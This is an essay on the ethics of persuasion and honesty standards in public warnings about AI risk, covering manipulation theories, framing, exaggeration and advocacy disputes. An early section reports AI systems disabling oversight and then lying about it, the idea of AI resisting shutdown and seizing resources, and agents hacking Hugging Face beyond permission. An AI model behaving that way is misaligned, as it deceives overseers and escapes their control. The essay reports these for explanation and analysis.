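# Ethics of persuasion and quality standards in public communication about AI risk

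## Who warns the public about AI, and what they claim

Public communication about AI risk consists of books, films, online videos, open letters, advertisements and posts that tell a general audience that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Writers on the subject also use the term existential risk, which covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The people who produce this material want to persuade the public, and usually also want people to take action, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator or backing a ban. Critics object to their arguments, their methods, or both.

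### How an AI system could escape control

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than programming its behaviour line by line. An automatic process adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure. The worry begins with the fact that a system can score well without learning to do what the engineers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the measure is a poor stand-in for the goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that they were right, but no more accurate. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment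 is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is called misaligned.

The argument for catastrophe is that a slightly wrong goal, which is only a bug in a coin game, could be disastrous in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Whatever its goal, such a system will do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off. So it might hide its plans, resist shutdown and take resources that people need, all without any ill will. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine built to make paperclips that turns all available matter, including humans, into paperclips.

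Bengio and colleagues break the danger into three conditions. AI systems need the capabilities to undermine human control, they need a tendency to use those capabilities that way, and people need to deploy them where they have the access to do damage. All three must hold, so a reader can accept every example of misalignment and still doubt the conclusion. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, lists four capabilities that would be enough to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, concealing thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination among many agents. He adds that companies already train for very similar skills. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the possibility that humans lose control by deliberately releasing highly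 autonomous systems.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks and models had disabled oversight only in laboratory settings. That judgment now looks dated. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed in July that its most advanced models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face got in touch, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026). The agents broke into real systems, though this still falls short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, where getting control back is extremely costly or impossible.

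### Three claims that people run together

People who warn the public about AI make three different claims, often in the same statement: that AI could do serious harm, that it could kill everyone, and that it probably will.

Of the claims made in warnings about AI, the claim of serious harm requires an audience to accept the least. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that makes only this claim. They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress outruns people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that progress. The letter does not mention extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), supports the letter and would have been more explicit, but he considers the omission one of its key moves because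 it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, so anyone who warns of extinction has to show how it could. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for permanent loss of control that leaves humanity alive but marginalised, or stuck in a dystopia. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time.

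Whether someone can call extinction likely depends on their p(doom), the field's term for a person's own estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Irving's is about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade in a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A group of "superforecasters", people with a better than average record of prediction, estimated 0.38% by the end of the century, which The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares with much higher figures. Only Irving's estimate comes near what most people mean by "likely". Hubinger's is alarming, but it supports only the weaker claim that extinction is possible and the chance is too high to ignore.

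The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most established groups in the field, goes further. Its researchers write in *The Problem* (2024) that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result "will be an unprecedented catastrophe". Even this claim is conditional and does not predict that anyone will build such AI.

These claims are easily confused when people repeat them. Hubinger was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability for that date, and the probability Hubinger gave was for a later one. The Irish Times column opened with a chance of more than 10 per cent that everyone dies by 2030 and attributed the forecast to the whistleblower, though neither Coxon nor Hubinger had made it.

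### The material and the people behind it

Books leave the most room for argument. The current example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features brought to US cinemas in March 2026, follows its co-director Daniel Roher, a father-to-be, as he tries to understand the world his child will inherit. A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go, and the one critics and supporters cite most often is *AI 2027*, by the non-profit AI Futures Project. Warnings also take the form of open letters, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, and resignation posts, such as Coxon's announcement.

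Online video reaches people who would not open any of these. On October 3, 2026, a campaign named Team Human had creators publish videos calling for a global slowdown and ask their followers to sign a statement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supported the campaign, said the creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined. This total counts subscriptions, so it doesn't show how many people watched. MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026 with a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor ads in New York.

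The speakers vary as much as the formats. Irving writes as a researcher, and Hubinger as company staff. Campaign groups want a particular law. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), Miotti used the attention Coxon had drawn to argue for the worldwide ban that ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, seeks. Journalists such as Jesse Singal explain the dispute to readers who have not followed it. Nearly 60 creators spent July 2026 at a bootcamp in Berkeley, which Transformer covered in *Plz Don’t Kill Us* (2026). The rules required one short video a day on any subject, as long as it was not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel.

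These categories overlap. Hubinger is also a researcher. MIRI paid part of the bootcamp's costs, so a campaign group may have contributed to a creator's video that doesn't look like a campaign.

### How the audience grew

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2014 and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. The AI safety field nevertheless avoided the public for years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Researchers preferred to talk to executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology they worried about.

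In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It drew more than 30,000 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under the conditions at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May to speak freely.

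On May 30, a one-sentence statement called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

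The sentence assumes that a risk of extinction exists, and it ranks the work of reducing it. It gives no probability, date or account of how the extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it, which was much of its strength. The lack of detail also makes the sentence easy to exaggerate. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes scientists warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the front page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* describes experts calling the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The signatories compared priorities, not the sizes of the dangers. A person can want a smaller risk on the list because so few people are working on it, so signing the sentence doesn't show that someone thought the dangers comparable, and the signatories did not sign the headline.

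Later appeals asked for more or raised other concerns. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories soon afterwards. In February 2026 the institute funded $8 million of American advertising. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes 60-second spots in which the narrators talk about children's friendships, creativity and jobs.

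The warnings of September 2026 reached a far larger audience than earlier ones. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. The argument had barely changed. To explain the larger audience, Lichtenberg points to existing public anger about data centres and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible to people because they keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against a warning.

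Soon afterwards, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to them, about level with crime. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) reports these figures.

### Persuading, informing, misleading

Persuasion means deliberately changing someone's beliefs or attitudes through communication. Informing means giving people relevant facts so that they can judge for themselves. The two overlap, since a good argument does both.

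Lying is asserting what one believes to be false so that others will believe it. A columnist who garbles a forecast by mistake has not lied. It is also possible to mislead without lying, by using true statements to create a false belief. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. A video could report this accurately but omit that the mechanisms were simulated and that the experimenters had told the models to reach their goal "at all costs". Many viewers would wrongly conclude that the models had disabled real oversight mechanisms.

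Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. One hard case is a commercial Anthropic ran in July 2026, described in Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* (2026). A voice asks who will hit the brakes if things get out of hand, and the picture then cuts to a cemetery. The cut suggests a claim about extinction that the company doesn't state. Whether this bypasses viewers' judgment or only illustrates a real worry depends on how manipulation is defined.

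### Two complaints

One complaint is that the material is weakly argued. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that predictions of doom rest on "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence", which treats it as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Pinker argues that real intelligent systems solve some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that the case does not depend on this conception. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass humans.

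That deals with the word "intelligence" better than it deals with power. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), written by a professor, objects that a superintelligence would not automatically get its way, since paperclip factories need planning permission and would meet lawsuits and protests. It is fair to ask for the missing step from intelligence to power, but the objection assumes that the system would seek permission, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face acted without it.

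People who want the warnings to succeed make the same complaint. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) says that MIRI's November advertisement never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. rcc doesn't object to emotional appeals, but says this one persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad, which they already believed.

The other complaint is that the material persuades by improper means, however good the argument is. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warning people a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Axios reports that other critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the leading firms.

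Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Mowshowitz offers better evidence than a denial by reporting that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak. This counts against a coordinated sales campaign, but it does not rule out that the companies use the fear in their own advertising, because a firm can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold. Even proof of a sales motive would not show that the warning is false.

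## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes three rival families of theories, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has trouble with at least one ordinary example.

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the clearest case of bypassing reason: a message too brief to notice makes somebody buy a drink without thinking. If manipulation had to work like that, almost nothing would qualify, because people who give in to a guilt trip still deliberate. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser definition, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This covers many deceptions and also tricks of wording, but it excludes a teenager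 who openly nags for a new phone, and nagging is a standard example of manipulation. Defining manipulation as any influence that isn't rational is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview.

Robert Noggle's trickery account, from 1996, holds that a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make people fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with groundless suspicion. The account allows honest emotional appeals, since making people afraid of something that really is dangerous is not a trick. Peer pressure is harder for the account to explain, because teenagers who push a friend to smoke need not deceive the friend about anything.

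Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether an influence is manipulative whenever the manipulator thinks the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, or only when it really is faulty. This matters for AI risk because the two sides of that debate disagree about how much fear the facts justify.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause displeasure, and an intimidated patient takes it without being convinced. The patient could refuse, but would then face the doctor's displeasure. Defining manipulation as pressure fits nagging and peer pressure well, but it misses pure misdirection, which fools people without pressuring them. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

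In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure with a single definition of manipulation as inducing a mistake. Under this definition, someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will fit every case. Anne Barnhill suggests, more practically, identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

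### Four techniques in AI warnings

Ominous music in a trailer can affect how viewers judge its subject, and people tend not to notice this kind of effect. *The Effect of Background Music in Shark Documentaries on Viewers' Perceptions* (Nosal, Keenan and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people watched footage of sharks. Those who heard ominous music rated sharks more negatively than those who heard uplifting music or silence. According to *The influence of background music and narrative setting on anthropomorphic judgements*, viewers who explain their reading of a scene mostly credit the pictures rather than the music.

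If manipulation is hidden influence, the music is manipulative, because few people notice how it affects their judgement, even though everyone can hear it. On the trickery account, the answer depends on whether dread is an appropriate response to the danger. It is if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, but not if Pinker is. A critic who calls the music a trick therefore has to show that the danger doesn't warrant dread.

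A vivid story is easier to defend. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, Robin McKenna (2025) imagines a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with almost no narration. The video contains no explicit argument, but it gives viewers reasons to object to factory farming, and those who change their minds are responding rationally. A story about AI in 2030 can also help people understand how a disaster might unfold, but unlike the farm footage, it isn't evidence of something that happened. On the trickery account, storytellers manipulate people if they add detail to make the outcome feel more likely than they themselves believe it is.

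Framing means choosing which aspects of a subject to emphasize. A writer who reports a 10% risk of death could just as truthfully report a 90% chance of survival, and some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have surgery when they hear the survival figure. Picking one version for its effect is hidden influence, because readers rarely notice that the wording swayed them. It is harder to call this trickery, since the reader ends up with a true belief, but it becomes trickery if the writer expects the figure to cause more alarm or comfort than the writer thinks is warranted. Printing both figures removes most of the problem.

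Leaving out the best counterargument is the least emotional of these techniques, but I think it is the most clearly manipulative on any account of manipulation except the one that defines it as pressure.

When a writer leaves out opposing evidence, readers think the case is stronger than the writer knows it to be, and they can't see what is missing. McKenna describes a philosopher who claims to present the facts without spin but gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments, and calls this manipulative, perhaps even deceptive. Reassuring articles can also mislead in this way. An article that reports the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but leaves out Irving's 50% is no fairer than one that does the reverse.

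A writer who leaves out an objection because they have never come across it isn't tricking anyone. Michael Klenk's theory would still count some of these writers as manipulative, because it defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons.

None of the four techniques puts much pressure on anyone, since a viewer can freely stop watching. Pressure comes in when a creator asks viewers for something. Telling followers that only a coward would refuse to sign is peer pressure, even if every fact in the video is correct.

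### Informing instead of persuading

A communicator could avoid many of these problems by not trying to persuade at all. Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend this in "Five rules for evidence communication", which Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise and test. The overarching rule is to inform and not persuade. The others are to:

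- present benefits and harms in a balanced way, while making clear where the weight of evidence lies
- disclose uncertainties
- state how good the evidence is
- correct in advance the false claims that readers are likely to meet.

One reason for these rules is that some decisions belong to the audience. A patient choosing a treatment, or a voter in a referendum, needs the evidence more than the expert's opinion. The other reason is that people can trust a source that doesn't deserve it, and an honest statement of uncertainty helps them judge how far to rely on what they read. Texts written to persuade tend to leave out such statements. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* lists the usual temptations, such as a "helpful" selection of data or cutting uncertainty for the sake of clarity.

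Kerr and colleagues tested whether readers would trust balanced texts less. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 UK adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Some read a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website, and others read a version that followed the five rules. Average trust was almost the same, at 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ. Readers who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one.

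In a second experiment, on nuclear power, readers trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly. Neither experiment was about AI, though the finding about doubters should interest anyone whose warnings currently reach mainly people who agree.

Informing people without trying to persuade them is a good rule for advisers. It makes less sense for a group collecting signatures, because the group has already taken a side and would mislead people by pretending otherwise. The group can still follow the other four rules.

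Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, offer five principles that still allow a communicator to persuade: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a clear statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, but others are only means to an end, and scientists may trade those off against each other.

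Their main example is a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. Its projections of sea level rise were incomplete because of uncertainty about the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result. Caution can mislead people too, and an article on AI that covers only measured harms could lead readers to underestimate the danger in the same way.

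### When openness misleads

Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. As Moore (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, people who accept a scientific claim assume that claims meeting scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions work well enough that scientists make only claims that meet them. Climate sceptics typically accept the standards but doubt the institutions. Many people judge the institutions against an idealised picture of science, so learning how research really works can lead them to reject sound results.

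In 2009, a cache of climate scientists' emails became public. One email described using a colleague's "trick" on temperature data "to hide the decline". Closer inspection found no fraud, although the wording had suggested it. John concludes that scientists may sometimes hide complications, or give a falsely precise figure, if this leads people to believe what the evidence supports. This is called "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

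A viewer who learns that AI researchers built an artificial situation to elicit misbehavior from a model may decide that they rigged the result, although artificial situations are normal in experiments. *Lying increases trust in science* argues more generally that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible rather than lying to them.

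Moore points out that well-leading has no chance of working if the audience knows about it. It also depends on trust that the audience may not have. McKenna adds that, on John's own analysis, sceptics suspect scientists of serving their own interests, so every evasion they discover gives them more reason for suspicion.

Even if John is right about climate science, people who warn of extinction from AI can't rely much on the argument. As McKenna presents it, John's central rule is that scientists should communicate only claims that are well established in their field. Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, let alone how likely it is, so a communicator who hides that disagreement isn't leading the public towards settled science. Whether the stakes could excuse exaggeration anyway is a separate question.

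Moore also offers a better way to deal with public misunderstanding than concealment. Most people rely on intermediaries they trust, such as journalists, elected representatives or campaign groups, rather than inspecting research themselves. A video's technical notes can therefore be worth publishing even if hardly any viewers open them, because a journalist might read them.

### No wording is neutral

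One objection to all this advice is that nobody can inform people neutrally. Desmond (2023) agrees in *The ethics of expert communication* that all communication involves framing. A scientist who tried to avoid it would have to read out every article on the subject, and choosing which articles were relevant would also be framing. Even a doctor who gives both the death rate and the survival rate has to say one first.

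Writers can't avoid influencing readers through framing, but they are still responsible when they choose a frame to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a man on a packed subway train, who can't help bumping into other passengers but still isn't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

Desmond distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether a frame helps people pursue their own goals or tries to control their decision. Suppose a physicist detects a radiation leak, can't measure it, and tells the neighbours that it is highly dangerous. Desmond doesn't consider this manipulative, because the neighbours care about their health and can use the warning. That seems generous, since the physicist could easily add that nobody knows how bad the leak is. People who warn about AI also have less evidence than the physicist, who has detected a leak.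 The claim that AI could cause extinction is an inference.

McKenna defends framing an issue to suit an audience's values. For example, the legal scholar Dan Kahan recommends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business to innovate. McKenna argues that readers who then take the problem seriously are being rational, because the frame removed something that had kept them from considering the evidence. This defence works only if evidence follows, so it does not cover an AI warning that flatters a group's values but offers no argument.

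### The disclosure test

A writer or editor can check a draft by asking whether the audience would object if they learned how it influenced them. *The line between persuasion and manipulation*, a Scientific American blog post on science communication, explains the appeal of this test. Using psychological tricks on people while hiding them is deceptive. If the tricks still work after they are disclosed, the audience is more like people at a magic show, who know the performer will fool them.

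Most cinemagoers know that trailers use music to set a mood and wouldn't mind being told so, though they might mind if the same music accompanied something that looked like a news report. Readers would mind learning that a writer had cut the best objection because it was too convincing. The test also covers pressure, because people object to being nagged even when they know it is happening.

The test is unreliable when people are pleased with the outcome. Desmond imagines a fire at a packed rock concert, where announcing the fire could cause a stampede. The organisers instead say that a band member has had a medical emergency, and everyone gets out safely. Most of the crowd would probably thank them on learning the truth, so the lie passes the test. Yet the organisers used a falsehood to control people's decisions, which Desmond says could count as manipulation even though they meant well.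 They could have told the crowd that there was no time to explain and asked people to trust them and leave.

People who already fear AI may also forgive a misleading video if it wins others over. A writer should therefore imagine explaining the piece's methods to someone who rejects its conclusion. That person may object too readily, as many did to the climate scientists' emails, so an objection should count only if the person would still object after hearing why the writer used the method.

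## Whether a good cause justifies simplifying or exaggerating

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told Discover magazine that scientists who talk to the public face a "double ethical bind". They owe people the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster. Preventing it requires public support, which requires media coverage, and the media want scary scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. Schneider said that each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

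Critics often left out that last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions a Detroit newspaper editorial that used the remark to attack Schneider. According to Schneider (1996), the economist Julian Simon went further in a 1996 article for the American Physical Society's newsletter, quoting Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue was printed, but his corrected version still left out the ending. Schneider had explained the context to Simon months earlier.

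Schneider meant the remark as a complaint about soundbites, which leave too little time to go through all the caveats or describe all the plausible threats. He recommended finding metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at every length from editorials to books so that people who hear the short version can look up the rest. He also wanted scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values.

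The full quotation shows that Schneider wasn't recommending lies. It is less clear on whether he approved of leaving out doubts, because a "balance" between honesty and effectiveness sounds like giving up some of one to get more of the other. The remedies don't fully solve the problem. Most people who watch a 30-second clip about AI will never read the book behind it, so the clip has to be honest on its own.

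### The case for exaggerating, in numbers

Anyone who accepts that high stakes justify exaggeration can justify almost any overstatement. Suppose a misleading video lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, and misleading some viewers seems a minor harm by comparison.

The argument assumes that exaggeration works, which depends partly on whether anyone finds out. In a hypothetical case, an honest message convinces 20% of listeners, while an overstated one convinces 30% if nobody exposes it and 5% if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is p, the overstated message convinces an average of 30(1 − p) + 5p, or 30 − 25p, per cent of listeners. This is less than the honest message's 20% if the chance of exposure exceeds 40%.

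Exposure can also hurt honest speakers, because listeners who catch one person exaggerating may stop believing others who warn of the same danger. Suppose three honest speakers, with audiences of the same size, each lose 5 percentage points when the exaggeration is exposed. The average result is then 30 − 40p, and the threshold falls to 25%.

| Chance of exposure | Honest message | Overstated message | Overstated message, minus losses to the three other speakers |
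|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 27.5 | 26 |
| 25% | 20 | 23.75 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 60% | 20 | 15 | 6 |

In general, the threshold is G/(G + L), where G is what the speaker gains over honesty if nobody notices, and L is what the speaker and any allies lose, compared with honesty, if somebody does. In the example, G is 10, and L is 15 if only the speaker's losses count and 30 if the allies' losses count too.

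At a 10% chance of exposure, overstating does better in both versions, so this calculation can't support a complete ban on exaggeration. But campaigns rarely publish just one piece. Five pieces, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, have a 41% chance of at least one exposure. If one exposure discredits all five, the campaign's risk exceeds the 40% threshold. Success probably raises the risk too, since a video with millions of viewers attracts more hostile fact-checkers than one with hundreds.

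Honest speakers also risk false accusations, as Schneider found. Suppose an honest message had a 10% chance of attracting a false accusation, which would cut the share of listeners it convinced to 5%. It would then convince 18.5% of listeners on average, and the first threshold would rise from 40% to 46%. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities in the AI debate, and a speaker who wants to exaggerate will be tempted to guess that exposure is unlikely.

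### Objections that don't depend on getting caught

Even an exaggeration that nobody discovers takes a decision away from the listener. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world*, a forum post about lying, describes a person who steals money from a bank and gives it to a friend, saying it came from a poker game. The friend may be glad of the money, but might have refused it if they had known it was stolen.

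Suppose a speaker believes that the chance of extinction is 10% but tells an audience that it is 50%. Some listeners would support a worldwide ban at 50% but only stricter testing at 10%. The speaker has made that choice for them, which wrongs them even if the ban turns out to be the better policy.

The speaker may also be mistaken about the danger. If the true chance is 1%, a speaker who believes it is 10% but says 50% is off by a factor of ten and leaves the audience off by a factor of fifty. Honest communication gives listeners a chance to notice the mistake, but a speaker who exaggerates uses their own estimate to justify hiding the doubts that might have corrected it.

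People on the other side can use the same reasoning. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases could calculate that every year of delay would mean millions of deaths, and play down the risk of extinction to prevent them. If both sides do this, the public can't learn much from either.

### Hiding the larger fear

A speaker who thinks extinction is likely but talks in public about "some risks" also leaves the audience with a false belief. People usually do this to avoid sounding extreme. Coxon accuses AI executives of softening their public statements this way, and people who work on AI safety have received some of the harshest criticism for it.

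Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) after meeting many people who privately wanted to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work humans can. These people thought a halt was politically impossible, so in public they argued for something milder and didn't mention that they wanted a halt. Leahy and Alfour call this lying whenever it predictably leads others to false beliefs, whatever the motive.

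Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps developing stronger models but promises safety measures to match. They said that many supporters praised these policies much more loudly than they stated their view that development should stop. They wrote that, as a result, people had told them many times that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, and that each person's silence had made it harder for the next person to speak.

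One commenter on the post objected that this is misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but isn't what people normally call a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, complains about readers who insisted that lies of omission aren't lies. Those readers may be right about the word, but misleading people without lying can do just as much damage.

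A more sympathetic response was *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation between Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had worked at Conjecture before moving to Washington. OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously for mentioning extinction. Extinction risk also takes a long time to explain and is many steps removed from any particular bill, so it was tempting to mention it briefly and spend the meeting on nearer dangers such as terrorists using AI.

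OliviaJ also worried about tone. Officials often hear that AI has immense potential but also immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation and safety. The people saying this may mean every word, but they don't sound as if they think everybody might die. OliviaJ doubted that officials who hear this message take a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously.

The two broadly agreed that a person needn't explain extinction to every contractor or in every meeting, but shouldn't say "some chance of catastrophe" while believing that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. People who think it less likely shouldn't exaggerate either. Habryka was harsher about people who ask others to hide their connections to the AI safety movement, because the public may never trust the movement again if it learns of the concealment, which would make L very large in the calculation above.

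Habryka also accused Conjecture of the behaviour it condemned. According to Habryka, Alfour had tried hard months earlier to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, because they would upset relations with OpenAI. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture but thought that Conjecture, too, often left things out knowing that this would mislead people. If so, Leahy and Alfour were inconsistent, but their criticism of others could still be right.

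### Blunt messages to lawmakers

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that policy groups worry too much about the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as acceptable in politics. In Alfour's view, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, and persuading them is the easiest part once they are told plainly, because they already want to stay alive. Alfour designed the lobbying plan that ControlAI follows, and reported that by February 2026 the organization had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and won the support of 112.

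A commenter replied that only about 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were members of the House of Lords or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter searched for statements on AI by five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. That same month, 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion about AI, so signing may require little of an MP.

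Later figures are more favourable. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 supporters by May 2026, after sixteen months of work by about three full-time staff. Of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest comparison, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. Both writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

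These numbers are good evidence against the advice that politicians can't bear to hear about extinction. They are weaker evidence that bluntness works better than moderation, because nobody gave a softer briefing to a similar set of lawmakers. The statement that politicians sign is also milder than the briefings, so a politician who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it. It reports that scientists and company heads consider the extinction risk a global priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise security, and calls for binding regulation.

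ControlAI had earlier campaigned against deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video and audio of real people). In the comments on Alfour's post, Habryka called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied it was misleading and said the arguments were in a report linked from the campaign page. If Habryka's suspicion is right, the campaign gave the public a lesser worry in place of the main one, a fault that Leahy and Alfour criticised in 2023.

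Some people in the field think all these standards are too high for politics. They argue that hardly any successful campaign meets the standard of reasoning researchers expect of each other, and that a large movement needs allies, such as unions and copyright groups, whose arguments researchers may consider bad. A comment on *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* says that politics requires some deception, or at least keeping quiet about inconvenient evidence.

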